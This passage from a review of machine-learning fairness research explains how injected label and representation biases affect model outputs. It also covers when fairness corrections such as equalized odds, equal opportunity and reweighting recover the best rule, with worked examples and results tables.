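Akpinar and colleagues' sandbox is a Python library that runs the whole procedure. The user chooses a dataset, the biases to inject, a type of model, a fairness correction and the measures to report, and the program plots the results for each amount of injected bias. It can inject several biases at once or restrict one to part of a group, such as its positive cases. It is mainly meant to test whether a correction undoes a bias of known size, so it compares the corrected model's predictions with the labels from before the injection. Its developers recommend it for research and teaching, and say it needs more work and evaluation before organisations rely on it.

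Baumann, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023), in *Bias on Demand*, generate entire datasets from equations, with a separate parameter for the strength of each bias. In simplified notation, let G be 1 for people in the disadvantaged group and 0 for everyone else. Then

R = N − h·G

P = R − m·G + noise

S = a·R − b·Q − k·G + noise.

R stands for a person's real resources, such as skill or salary, and N is a random starting value. P is the recorded version of R. Q is another characteristic, such as the person's home district, which can depend on R and G. The true label is positive if S exceeds a cutoff. The parameters a and b determine how much R and Q matter. The strength of historical bias is set by h for the resources and k for the outcome, and m sets the strength of measurement bias. Setting h, k and m to zero removes these biases. A similar equation can make the recorded label wrong.

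Suppose someone in group B would have a skill level of 5 if there were no bias. With h = 1 and m = 0, the person's real skill is 4, perhaps because of worse schooling, and the record correctly gives 4. With h = 0 and m = 1, the real skill is 5, but the record gives 4, apart from noise. The model receives the same number in both cases, but the person is more likely to be qualified if the record is wrong. Nobody could tell from the feature alone which case applies, but whoever wrote the equations knows.

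To create representation bias, the generator keeps the members of the disadvantaged group with the lowest resources, which is harsher than removing members at random. If the employer kept the least skilled members of group B in the same way, it could still keep 400 people, as in the table, but far fewer than 30% of them would be qualified. To omit a variable, the user hides R from the model.

With both of these tools, the user has to decide which bias to test. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) present SAVAGE, a program that searches for the most damaging bias, in *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption*. They argue that tests with random errors are too easy, because real errors tend to follow patterns. In 398 public census tables, they looked at the columns that had gaps, and for 91% of them they could use the other columns to predict with high accuracy which entries were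 missing.

The user of SAVAGE picks a type of error (missing values, wrong labels or missing people), a score to damage and a limit on the share of records the program may alter. The user can also rule out implausible patterns. A dependency graph records which attributes make an error more likely. For example, an arrow from "group" to "recorded label" means the chance of a wrong label depends on the group. A template then specifies how to change the matching records, such as by flipping their labels with a certain probability.

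The search starts with patterns based on one attribute, such as age, and tunes the details of each, including the age range and the probability of an error. It does the tuning by Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose the next values to try. Each trial corrupts the training data, runs the full cleaning and training process, and scores the resulting model. The search then keeps the few most damaging patterns, adds another attribute to each, and tunes them again, repeating this until the damage stops increasing or the patterns reach a set length. It needs no access to the model's internal workings.

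In a diabetes dataset, the most damaging pattern erased values for people who had diabetes, no family history of it and at most two pregnancies. An earlier benchmark's hand-written patterns did not include missing values that depend on the diagnosis itself. As a control, Zhu and colleagues also tried 100 random corruptions with the same budget and kept the most damaging one.

All this retraining takes time. On 30,000 mortgage applications, searching directly with one of the slow data-cleaning programs took over three hours. For slow programs, the researchers instead searched with a faster program and fine-tuned the result on the slow one, which took less than 20 minutes in total.

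| | Sandbox | Bias on Demand | SAVAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting data | Real or synthetic | Synthetic | Real |
| Who chooses the bias | The user | The user | The program, within the user's limits |
| What the dose is | Share of records altered | Size of a parameter in an equation | Maximum share of records altered |
| What the user can learn | Whether a correction undoes a given bias | How biases act when the truth is known | How much damage a plausible error could do |

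SAVAGE's results describe a bad case but don't show how likely it is. They may also exaggerate the damage somewhat. The published algorithm scores every candidate pattern on the same test set used for the final result, so part of the winning pattern's effect may come from chance features of that set. A second test set, not used in the search, would give a fairer figure.

*Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) describes a method that looks for small sets of training labels that would change one person's prediction if they were altered. The employer could use it to check whether a rejected applicant's result depends on a few doubtful labels.

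### The starting data may already be biased

An injection experiment treats its starting data as unbiased, but real data rarely is. The mammogram researchers acknowledge that they assumed the original labels were correct. The sandbox relies on the same assumption about any dataset the user loads.

Suppose 750 people in group B of the employer's training set are qualified, but past assessors wrongly failed 150 of them. The records list the other 600 as qualified. If the employer flips 20% of those labels to "unqualified", 480 remain, so the records now mislabel 36% of the qualified people instead of 20%. The point that the employer plots at a dose of zero therefore represents a dose of 20%.

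The clean test set has the same fault. About 94 of its group B members are qualified, but only 75 are labeled qualified. If a model correctly identifies some of the other 19 as qualified, the employer will count those predictions as mistakes.

The experiment can still show how additional errors change the predictions. To learn what the original errors do, the employer would have to assume that the effect follows the same pattern below the level of error already in the data. Akpinar and colleagues accept that this extrapolation may be useful when the user knows which bias the data contain. Otherwise, they strongly recommend using only synthetic data.

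Some real datasets have two labels per person, one more reliable than the other. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) used one with 856 school pupils, training models on people's guesses about how the pupils would do and testing them on the actual results. The bias in such a dataset is realistic, and the more reliable labels are a better standard for judging it, but the analyst can't choose how much bias there is. Such datasets are also rare and small, and Defrance and colleagues expect that even the actual results contain some bias.

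Another way to add a bias is to use real disagreements between the people who label data. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* describes experiments with hand-drawn outlines of objects in images. For photographs of faces, the researchers shrank the outlines by computer for 0% to 100% of the women, so they knew exactly where the errors were. For skin lesions, they had two to five human outlines per image and used the looser ones for patients with darker skin. Those errors are more realistic, but the tighter outlines aren't necessarily correct. In a last dataset, which had one outline per lesion and was not altered, the researchers could not tell whether differences between groups came from wrong labels.

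Synthetic data solve the baseline problem because the analyst writes the rule that produces the true labels. The analyst can also compare the same simulated person with and without the bias, which is impossible with real people. *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence* (2023) does this with a program called SimBA, which creates matched pairs of artificial brain scans. If a group is small, the analyst can generate as many members of it as the test needs.

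Synthetic data lack the complexity of real data. The equations in Bias on Demand are mostly linear, and most of its biases simply shift a group's values by a fixed amount. Baumann and colleagues note that a real bias could change how widely the values vary. The groups may also not correspond to real ones. SimBA's groups are hypothetical people with a deformation in some part of the brain, and choosing that part requires expert knowledge, according to the survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024). *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues, 2025) generates loan data with agent-based modelling, which simulates individuals who follow set rules. Its results also depend on whether those rules resemble real behaviour.

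## Do the outputs reflect the bias that was put in?

Whether a model's outputs reflect the bias put into its training data depends mostly on the kind of bias. When Ceccon and colleagues added bias to seven datasets, changing a group's labels often had a large effect on how the model treated that group, while deleting most of the group from the training data usually had little effect.

Five of the seven datasets are tables, which record who earned over $50,000 (Adult), who did not reoffend (Compas), which US communities have little violent crime (Crime), which borrowers are good credit risks (German) and who has a job (Folktables). The other two are the NIH chest X-rays and Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of skin photographs in which the model has to recognise tumours. Ceccon and colleagues used Adult twice, once with sex as the protected attribute and once with marital status, which makes eight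 comparisons. The protected attribute was never an input to the model.

In one set of runs, they removed 0%, 20%, 80% or 100% of the disadvantaged group from the training and validation data. In another, they flipped the same percentages of the group's positive labels to negative. They trained ten models at each percentage and tested them all on a clean test set. The table gives the average equal opportunity gap for logistic regression on tabular data and neural networks on image data. The sAUC column shows how well the other features predict the protected attribute.

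| Dataset and attribute | sAUC | Gap with no added bias | Whole group removed | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, sex | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Crime, ethnicity | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Adult, sex | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Skin photographs, skin type | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
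| German, age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Compas, race | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Folktables, race | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Removing 80% of a group never changed the gap by more than three points, and none of those changes was statistically significant. Removing the whole group widened the gap significantly in only two cases, Adult by sex and the chest X-rays. Adult has almost 49,000 records, so about 2,500 women would have remained in the training set even after an 80% cut. The experiment tested no cuts between 80% and 100%, so it can't show how few women the training set could contain before the gap widened significantly.

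Flipping 20% of women's positive labels in the Adult dataset, roughly 280 labels, widened the gap to 0.21. Removing all of the roughly 12,500 women from the data had the same effect. When all of women's positive labels were flipped, the model correctly identified only 5% of high-earning women, down from 53%, while the figure for men hardly changed.

### How a model learns a bias against a group

On Folktables, flipping every positive label in the disadvantaged group widened the gap by only four points. A model can treat a group differently only if its inputs indicate who belongs to that group, and Folktables has weak proxies for race.

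Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, derive this from the law of total probability. A model trained in the ordinary way learns how often people with features x have a positive label. With two groups, that is a weighted average:

P(y | x) = P(A | x) · P(y | x, A) + P(B | x) · P(y | x, B),

where y means a positive recorded label. Take the employer from the previous section, with a fifth of its applicants in group B, and an applicant from that group whose features indicate a 90% chance of being qualified. If the employer flips 60% of group B's positive labels, only 36% of such people in group B will be recorded as qualified. If the features give the group away, the model will learn a score of 0.36 for this applicant and reject them. If the features make group B only 70% likely, the score is 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7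 × 0.36, or 0.52, which is just enough for approval. If they reveal nothing about the group, the score is 0.79, and it is the same for an identical applicant from group A.

The harm isn't proportional to the share of labels flipped. If the model can tell exactly who belongs to a group, flipping a fraction f of the group's positive labels turns a score of p into p(1 − f). Suppose the model approves anyone who scores above 0.5. Flipping 20% of the positive labels then changes the decision only for people whose original score was between 0.5 and 0.625, while flipping 50% means nobody in the group is approved. The results for women in the Adult dataset roughly follow this pattern. With 0%, 20%, 80% and 100% of the labels flipped, the model found 53%, 40%, 7% and 5% of the high-earning women.

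In the table, the four comparisons with an sAUC above 0.9 have the widest gaps once all the positive labels are flipped. But the datasets differ in many other ways, so Ceccon and colleagues also took two of them and deleted the strongest proxies one at a time before injecting label bias. With fewer proxies, the gap widened less as they injected more bias, especially on Adult.

*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* restates an experiment in which Jones and colleagues gave false labels to 25% of one group's positive cases. They tested 11 combinations of medical dataset and protected attribute. Accuracy did not fall significantly in any combination where a classifier's AUC for recognising the group was below 0.9. Above 0.9, the group with false labels generally lost accuracy and the other group was mostly unharmed. However, all the combinations above 0.9 used chest X-rays and all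 those below it used skin or eye images, so the type of image could explain some of the difference.

The mammogram study, *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, avoids that problem by using one kind of image throughout. The researchers relabelled 30% of the patients with borderline dense tissue. When they did this only to images from Fujifilm machines, which a network can identify perfectly, the model found 75% of Fujifilm's dense cases instead of 92%. Its results for the other two manufacturers changed by less than one point. When they did it to a random third of all images, which no network could tell apart from the rest, the model still found 91% of dense cases in every third. The validation labels were correct in both experiments. The random third contained far more false labels than the Fujifilm images, so the number of errors can't explain why Fujifilm's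 results suffered more.

False labels also seem to make a model use information about the group. Jones and colleagues froze their trained networks and retrained only the last layer to predict the protected attribute. In networks trained on the altered labels, the predictions were better the more clearly the images revealed the group. Networks trained on the original labels showed no significant such relationship.

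### Why adding people can make the gap wider

If the employer has no records from group B, the model applies to group B what it learned from group A. The applicant in the example then scores 0.90, provided that the same features indicate skill in both groups. The employer then adds records of 2,000 people from group B, with 60% of the qualified ones recorded as unqualified. If the features reveal the group, the applicant's score falls to 0.36, so adding the biased records leaves the applicant worse off than having no records from group B.

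Ceccon and colleagues tested this by flipping 20% of the disadvantaged group's positive labels, then comparing models trained with and without the group. Including the group widened the gap by 13 points for marital status in Adult, 11 in Crime, nine in German and five in the skin photographs. It made little difference for Adult by sex, Folktables and Compas, and narrowed the gap by three points for the chest X-rays. They conclude that when labels are even slightly biased, it can be better to leave the group out of training completely.

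Their evidence for that is thin. Among the cases where including the group did harm, only marital status had an effect clearly larger than the variation between runs. Even in that case, including unmarried people had widened the gap by seven points before anyone flipped a label. In the original data, 45% of married people and 7% of unmarried people are high earners, so a model trained on both learns to give lower scores to anyone who looks unmarried. Much of the 13 points may therefore come from a difference that was already in the data.

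Ceccon and colleagues urge practitioners not to use their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They recommend that organisations with only a few carefully labelled records from a disadvantaged group prioritise using them for testing over training. The employer would therefore check the labels of the 250 people from group B in its test set before collecting records from 2,000 more for training.

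### The evidence that representation matters

Research on face recognition contributed much to the belief that models are unfair because people are missing from their training data. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) examined two standard collections of faces and found that 79.6% of the people in one and 86.2% in the other had lighter skin. It also introduced a collection balanced by gender and skin type, and used it to test three commercial systems that classify faces by gender, which misclassified darker-skinned women most often. According to *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021), companies responded by collecting more data on the groups their systems often misclassified, which reduced the errors and often raised overall accuracy too.

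This shows that a test set with few darker-skinned women can hide a serious failure. It is weaker evidence about training data, because Buolamwini and Gebru tested finished products and did not vary their training data. The companies' later improvements suggest that more data helped, but the companies could have changed other things too.

Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, trained networks on the NIH chest X-rays with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images from women. They kept the total number of images the same, as well as the number of images per disease for each sex. Models trained on only one sex had a lower AUC on the other. Even with 25% of the images from the under-represented sex, the average AUC for that sex was significantly lower than with a balanced set. But women's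 results were about as good with a balanced set as with one made up entirely of women, even though the balanced set had half as many images of women.

This partly agrees with the findings of Ceccon and colleagues, since the chest X-rays were one of their two cases in which removing the group did significant harm. The designs also differ, as Larrazabal and colleagues replaced women's images with men's, while Ceccon and colleagues only removed women's. Larrazabal and colleagues used all the images, and some patients in the NIH collection have as many as 184, so a few people could have had a large influence on the results.

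In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023), Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues repeated the comparison with one image per patient. The share of women in training still mattered, strongly for some diseases. But in the NIH collection, models were better at detecting a collapsed lung in men even when they had trained only on women. In a second collection, CheXpert, the difference was reversed. The researchers also tested models on the collection they had not trained on. The large gap appeared only in tests on NIH, whichever collection the model had trained on. Something in the NIH test images or labels was probably responsible, and changing the share of women in the training data would not have fixed it.

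Rolf and colleagues ran a similar experiment on five datasets, keeping the training set the same size and varying one group's share. In one task, a network classified small photographs of animals and vehicles by whether they move by air or land. Overall error rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training set. Error also rose on a skin lesion dataset when fewer than 20% of the training photographs came from patients aged 55 or over. The group's share affected overall performance less on the three non-image datasets, which included Adult, with groups defined by sex.

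They describe a group's error with the formula

error ≈ σ²·n_g^(−p) + τ²·n^(−q) + δ,

where n_g is the number of training records from the group and n the number from all groups. The other symbols are constants that they estimate from the data. The first term shrinks as the group's own records increase, the second as anyone's do, and δ is the error that no amount of data would remove. In the animal and vehicle photographs, the second term was almost zero, so the other group's pictures hardly helped. In Adult, the course records and the book reviews, the total number of records had more influence. The estimates are noisy, and Rolf and colleagues caution against relying on their exact values.

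The formula also implies that a small group should often make up a larger share of the training data than of the population, even if the only aim is overall accuracy. If the groups differ only in size, a group's best share of the data is proportional to γ^(1/(p+1)), where γ is its share of the population. For the employer's group B, γ is 0.2, so with p = 1 the best share is √0.2 / (√0.2 + √0.8), or one third. Each additional record reduces error more in a group that has few records, which more than makes up for the group's small weight in the average.

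### Why the findings differ

Whether bias in the training data affects the outputs depends partly on whether the network needs a separate rule for the affected group. Alloula and colleagues fine-tuned a network to classify handwritten digits, coloured red or green, as odd or even. Leaving one colour out of the fine-tuning data hardly affected accuracy on that colour, but leaving out the low digits, or the high ones, sharply reduced accuracy on them. The groups were equal in size, in their share of odd digits and in the network's initial accuracy, so none of these can explain the difference. A network that can recognise a red 3 can also recognise a green 3, but this doesn't help it recognise an 8.

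They prove that if only the last layer is retrained and overall accuracy stays the same, changing the mix of groups can alter a group's accuracy by at most 2ε. Here ε is the total variation distance between the network's internal representations of two groups with the same label. The limit is loose in practice, since ε was about 0.085 for the two colours, which would still allow a change of 17 points.

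A model may easily recognise a group that doesn't need its own rule. Jones and colleagues could predict from a chest X-ray in the MIMIC collection whether a patient was 60 or older, with an AUC of 0.93. Yet in the same collection, Alloula and colleagues' models did no worse on older patients when trained without any. The models were detecting fluid around the lungs, which presumably looks much the same at any age. Leaving such a group out of the training data does little to worsen a model's performance on it, but biased labels still can, because a model that can recognise the group can learn a false rule for it.

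The number of people left in a group also matters. Ceccon and colleagues found harm in the Adult dataset only when no women were left, and Rolf and colleagues found that overall error usually rose only near the extremes. Models probably also need fewer examples per group to learn from tables with a few dozen columns than from images.

The choice of measure also accounts for some of the disagreement. Equal opportunity covers only positive cases, but Ceccon and colleagues also compared balanced accuracy, which averages the shares of positive and negative cases that a model gets right. For the skin photographs, removing patients with dark skin had no significant effect on the equal opportunity gap but significantly changed the balanced accuracy gap, from −0.01 to 0.03. For Adult by sex, the balanced accuracy gap went from zero to 0.06. Judged by balanced accuracy alone, representation appears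 to matter somewhat more.

### When the test set has the same bias

All these experiments used test labels without the injected bias. An organisation that doesn't know its labels are wrong will usually have the same errors in its test set. Ceccon and colleagues warn that label bias is then likely to go undetected.

How much bias a flawed test set hides depends on whether its errors follow a pattern. The employer's test set has 300 qualified people in group A and 75 in group B. Suppose past assessors wrongly failed 30 of those 75, all from one district, and made the same error in the training data. The model learns to reject qualified applicants from that district. It approves 40 of the other 45 qualified people in group B and 267 of the 300 in group A, or 89% of each. The 30 people from the district are recorded as unqualified, so the employer measures no gap between the groups' approval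 rates for qualified people. The model actually approved 40 of the 75 qualified people in group B, or 53%, so the actual gap is 36 percentage points.

Random errors hide less of the gap. If the assessors had failed 30 of the 75 qualified people at random, the 45 still recorded as qualified would be a fair sample of all 75, and the model would approve about the same share of both. The employer could therefore notice the gap, but would still misjudge the model's accuracy. If assessors had wrongly failed 80% of group B's qualified people, only 15 of the 250 people in the group would be recorded as qualified. A model that rejected all 250 would appear to be 94% accurate, when its true accuracy is 70%.

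### What an unchanged gap can mean

If the gap stays the same after an injection, the bias may have had no effect, or it may have harmed both groups. In Compas, flipping all the positive labels of Black defendants changed the gap only from 0.17 to 0.15. But the share of non-reoffenders whom the model identified fell from 68% to 7% among Black defendants and from 85% to 22% among White defendants. The features reveal little about race, so the model applied what it learned from the false labels to both groups. Another model, a support vector classifier, had a gap of zero because it predicted that everyone would reoffend.

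The formula from Jones and colleagues explains why Folktables was affected much less than Compas, although its proxies are equally weak. When a model can't recognise a group at all, flipping a fraction f of the group's positive labels multiplies everyone's score by about 1 − f·b, where b is the group's share of the data. In Folktables, b is 0.11, so flipping all of the group's positive labels lowers scores by only about a tenth. The group's share is much larger in Compas, so scores fall further.

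In the mammogram study, the researchers relabelled patients in a random third of the images and used equally faulty validation labels. The share of dense cases that the model found fell from about 91% to 83% in all three thirds, so an auditor comparing the thirds would have seen no gap before or after the relabelling. The employer therefore needs to report the approval rate of qualified people in each group as well as the gap between groups.

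An unchanged gap can also mean that the experiment was too small to detect a change. In German, removing everyone aged 25 or under changed the average gap from 0.07 to 0.06. But the test set held only about 100 borrowers, of whom roughly 11 were young and good credit risks, and the results varied so widely between runs that the true change could have been anything from a fall of about 11 points to a rise of nine. This is almost no evidence that removing the group had little effect on the gap. The average change in Compas was the same, but the range was only about two points either way, which is good evidence that the effect there was small.

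Decisions can also stay the same while scores change. A dose of 20% lowers a recognisable applicant's score from 0.90 to 0.72, which is still enough for approval. If the employer later hires fewer people and raises the threshold to 0.75, it will reject that applicant and still approve an otherwise identical one from group A. Comparing the average scores of qualified people in each group would reveal the change before it affected anyone.

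Finally, the result holds only for the features the model had. Suppose the employer flips labels in group B and finds no effect because its records contain nothing that identifies the group's members. If it later adds applicants' home districts, and group B is concentrated in a few of them, the same false labels could produce a large gap, so the employer would have to repeat the test.

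## Do fairness corrections remove a bias of known size?

A fairness correction is a change to the data, the training or the predictions, meant to make a model treat groups more equally. Pre-processing corrections alter the training data, for example by giving some records more weight. In-processing corrections add a fairness requirement to the training. Post-processing corrections adjust a finished model's predictions, often by setting a separate threshold for each group.

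An organisation that corrects a model trained on its own records usually can't tell whether the correction worked. It can see that a gap has narrowed, but it measures the gap with labels that may be wrong. Bias injection avoids this problem because the analyst still has the original data. If the employer deletes half of group B's qualified applicants from its training set, it can also train a model on the original set. A correction that works should produce nearly the same model from the damaged data as the employer gets from the original data.

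### How a constraint can undo missing cases

Equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues introduced alongside equal opportunity, requires a model to have the same true-positive rate and the same false-positive rate in both groups. The employer's model would have to approve equal shares of the qualified people in groups A and B, and equal shares of the unqualified people. Equal opportunity requires only that the true-positive rates match.

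Such a requirement rules out some models, so it would normally be expected to cost accuracy. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that it can improve accuracy when the training data are biased. In one version of their problem, each positive case in the smaller group stays in the training data with probability β and otherwise disappears. The best possible rule approves the same share of each group and is wrong equally often in both, with probability η. These errors occur at random. The labels are correct, but the features don't contain enough information to predict them all. If the smaller group's share of the population is r, and

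(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)β − η) > 0,

then the most accurate model that satisfies equalized odds on the damaged data is the best rule for the real population. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can apply a different rule to each group.

Suppose the employer's task is very noisy, with η = 0.4. Its training set has 8,000 people in group A and 2,000 in group B, and the best rule approves half of each group. Of the 1,000 people it approves in group B, 600 are qualified and 400 are not. Of the 1,000 it rejects, 400 are qualified and 600 are not. The employer then deletes the records of half of the group's qualified people, which leaves 300 qualified and 400 unqualified people among those the best rule approves. Rejecting all of them now produces 300 errors, while approving them produces 400. Rejecting them produces fewer errors whenever more than a third of the qualified people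 are missing, because fewer than 400 of the 600 then remain.

| Rule | Errors in group A | Errors in group B | Total | Satisfies equalized odds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule for both groups | 3,200 | 600 | 3,800 | Yes |
| Best rule for A, reject all of B | 3,200 | 500 | 3,700 | No |
| Reject everyone | 4,000 | 500 | 4,500 | Yes |

Training without a constraint selects the second rule because it has the fewest errors. Equalized odds excludes that rule, since a model that approves no qualified people in group B must also approve none in group A. Compared with the best rule, rejecting everyone would add 800 errors in group A and remove 100 in group B, so training with the constraint selects the best rule. The best rule still satisfies equalized odds on the damaged data because the deletions were random. It approves 300 of the 500 remaining qualified people in group B, or 60%, the same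 share as in group A.

The inequality generalizes this comparison to other values. Here its left side is 0.14, and it stays positive no matter how many of group B's qualified people are missing. If the groups were equal in size, the constraint would fail once more than two thirds of them were missing, because group A's errors would no longer outweigh group B's. Correction is needed less often when there is less noise. At η = 0.1, training without a constraint goes wrong only when about 89% of group B's qualified people are missing.

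### Deleted cases and false labels need different corrections

Equalized odds does not work if the employer flips labels instead of deleting people. Suppose it relabels half of group B's qualified people as unqualified. The best rule still approves 60% of those recorded as qualified, but it now approves 700 of the 1,500 people recorded as unqualified, or 47%, compared with 40% in group A. Equalized odds therefore excludes the best rule. Equal opportunity allows that rule because it ignores the false-positive rate.

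False labels also do damage at lower rates than deletions, since each one removes a positive case and adds a negative one. In this example, training without a constraint rejects all of group B once more than a sixth of its positive cases are falsely labelled negative. Training with an equal opportunity constraint recovers the best rule until five sixths are mislabelled.

Blum and Stangl also consider reweighting, which gives group B's positive cases more weight until positive cases make up the same share of both groups. The table summarises their results. Each "yes" for equal opportunity and equalized odds depends on an inequality like the one above.

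| Correction | Positive cases deleted | Positive labels flipped | Deletions and flips together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equalized odds | Yes | No | No |
| Reweighting | Yes | Yes | No |
| Demographic parity | No | No | No |

Reweighting can fail when two biases cancel out in the totals. Suppose group B has 200 qualified and 600 unqualified people. The records of 400 unqualified people go missing, and assessors wrongly fail 100 of the qualified ones. The file then lists 100 of the remaining 400 people as qualified, which is still a quarter, so reweighting changes nothing even though half of the qualified people have false labels.

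*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) proves that equal opportunity recovers the best rule only if the inequalities hold. It also extends the result to noise that varies from person to person, as long as the groups still have equal shares of positive cases. A correction that works once can fail if the bias recurs. If assessors in the noisy example falsified 20% of the remaining positive labels every year, 87% of the original positive labels would be false after nine years, which is more than the five sixths that equal opportunity can correct.

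### How much data does the correction need?

Akpinar and colleagues used their bias-injection sandbox to test the equalized odds result on limited data. They simulated people with three random features, put 20% of them in the smaller group, and set the noise at 40%. They then deleted varying shares of the smaller group's positive cases and trained logistic regression with and without the equalized odds constraint, repeating each setting 50 times.

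Their main measure was agreement, the share of test cases for which a model makes the same prediction as the best rule. (The formula printed in their paper gives the share of cases where the predictions differ, but the results they report are shares of matches.)

| Training cases | Average agreement with the constraint | Comparison with no constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.837 | Often worse when the bias was small or moderate |
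| 3,000 | 0.942 | Worse when 20% or fewer of the positive cases were missing |
| 30,000 | 0.982 | Better at almost every level of bias |

With 300 training cases, the smaller group has about 60 people, about 30 of them positive. Deleting 90% of the positives leaves about three, and the constrained model then matched the best rule for only about 64% of the group. It is discouraging that a model with seven parameters needed 30,000 cases, but the task was hard because, with 40% noise, even the best rule is right only 60% of the time. A less noisy task would probably need less data.

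More data did not help when the groups had different base rates, meaning that the best rule approves a larger share of one group than of the other. Akpinar and colleagues used 30,000 training cases, set these shares at 80% for the larger group and 50% for the smaller, and deleted 40% of the smaller group's positive cases. The constrained model matched the best rule for only 42.3% of the smaller group, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The constraint excludes the best rule, which it is supposed to recover, because that rule violates equalized odds even on undamaged data. The best rule finds 86% of the positive cases in the larger group and 60% in the smaller.

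This limits the theorem's practical use, because the employer can't use biased records to check the assumption. In the noisy example, deleting half of group B's qualified people lowers the recorded share of qualified people in the group from 50% to 33%. A real difference between the groups could produce the same figures.

The constraint also failed when one group's labels were noisier than the other's, and agreement for the smaller group fell as the difference in noise grew. This is consistent with Blum and Stangl's theory. It isn't evidence against equal opportunity, because the sandbox study didn't test equal opportunity in that setting. When Akpinar and colleagues deleted 99% of the smaller group regardless of label, agreement for that group fell to 0.694, presumably because too few people were left to learn from.

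A post-processing version of equalized odds did about as well as the in-processing one when the theorem's conditions held, but worse when base rates differed. The in-processing method could violate equalized odds slightly to gain accuracy, while the post-processing method had to satisfy the constraint exactly on the biased data.

### Corrections on familiar datasets

Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023), in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, injected the same kinds of bias into the training data of the Adult, Compas, German and bank marketing datasets. They tried 100 combinations of deletion rates for positive and negative cases and ten rates of label flipping, and left the test sets unchanged. Many corrections became less accurate and less fair as the bias grew, and were often less fair than ordinary logistic regression. Results were stable for reweighting and for exponentiated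 gradient, an in-processing method that repeatedly adjusts the weights of training cases to meet a fairness requirement.

A model can have stable results and a small fairness gap and still be useless. *JANUS* (Racicot, 2026) describes a data generator that can inject bias of a chosen strength, directly or through a proxy. In a test on the Adult dataset with injected bias, exponentiated gradient achieved "perfect" fairness by giving only 0.3% of people a positive prediction. A post-processing method that sets a separate threshold for each group reduced the direct demographic parity gap to 0.013, but left a gap of 0.193 through the proxy.

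Some corrections don't narrow the gap at all. *Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures* (2025) includes a test of FairBatch, which changes how often each group appears during training. On face photographs with the higher of two levels of label bias, the equalized odds gap was 0.29 with both ordinary training and FairBatch, and accuracy fell from 77% to 72% with FairBatch.

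### Matching the correction to the bias

If each correction suits only some biases, an organisation needs to know which to use. *FairSelect* (Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian, 2026) presents a toolkit that pairs each correction with the problem it is meant to address. The pairs include the following.

| Problem | Correction | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes depend on group membership | Reweighting | Weights records by their combination of group and outcome |
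| Too few examples of a group | SMOTE | Creates artificial records that lie between existing ones |
| False labels in borderline cases | Local massaging | Changes some labels near the decision boundary within each group |
| The same features mean different things in different groups | Separate models | Trains one model per group |
| Errors concentrated in one subgroup | Multiaccuracy boosting | Repeatedly adjusts predictions where errors remain |

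The study generated a synthetic dataset for each type of bias and applied the corrections singly and in combination. Single corrections narrowed the equalized odds gap by an average of 0.018 and lowered accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. Combinations narrowed the gap by an average of 0.033 and lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, but some widened the gap. These gains are modest for a test designed to suit the corrections. The study didn't measure agreement with an undamaged model, so a narrower gap doesn't prove that the correction undid the bias.

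Results were much worse on real records of 11,160 patients with an irregular heartbeat, where the task was to predict strokes within two years. Only 22.3% of runs with a single correction and 26.2% of runs with a combination narrowed the equalized odds gap. On average, single corrections widened the gap by 0.07 and combinations by 0.16. The test set had only about 350 strokes across four groups defined by race and sex, so individual results are noisy. But that noise affects models with and without corrections, so it doesn't easily explain why the gaps widened on average.

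One likely reason is that nobody knew which bias the patient records contained, if any. The test patients also came from different states and later years than the training patients, and 15% of them had strokes, compared with 7% in the training data. A correction fitted to the training patients may therefore not suit the test patients.

Knowing the bias makes a more specific remedy possible. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* describes one for the photographs where the researchers had shrunk the outlines of women's faces. Their model learns each group's style of outline separately and ignores the edges of the women's outlines during training. It then outlines every face in the style used for men. This was the only method they tried that consistently narrowed the true gap. The others included a penalty for unequal odds that relied on the shrunken outlines.

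The remedy works only if someone knows which group has the better labels. An automatic version chooses the group with the lower loss early in training, but that group may just be easier to predict.

### Limiting what the model can learn from

A model can learn a false rule about a group only if its inputs reveal who belongs to the group, so another approach is to change the inputs. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) tested this on 1,112 applications to a master's programme. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20. The researchers treated these scores as correct, then raised men's scores and lowered women's by a random amount that averaged b points, with b varied from 0 to 2.5.

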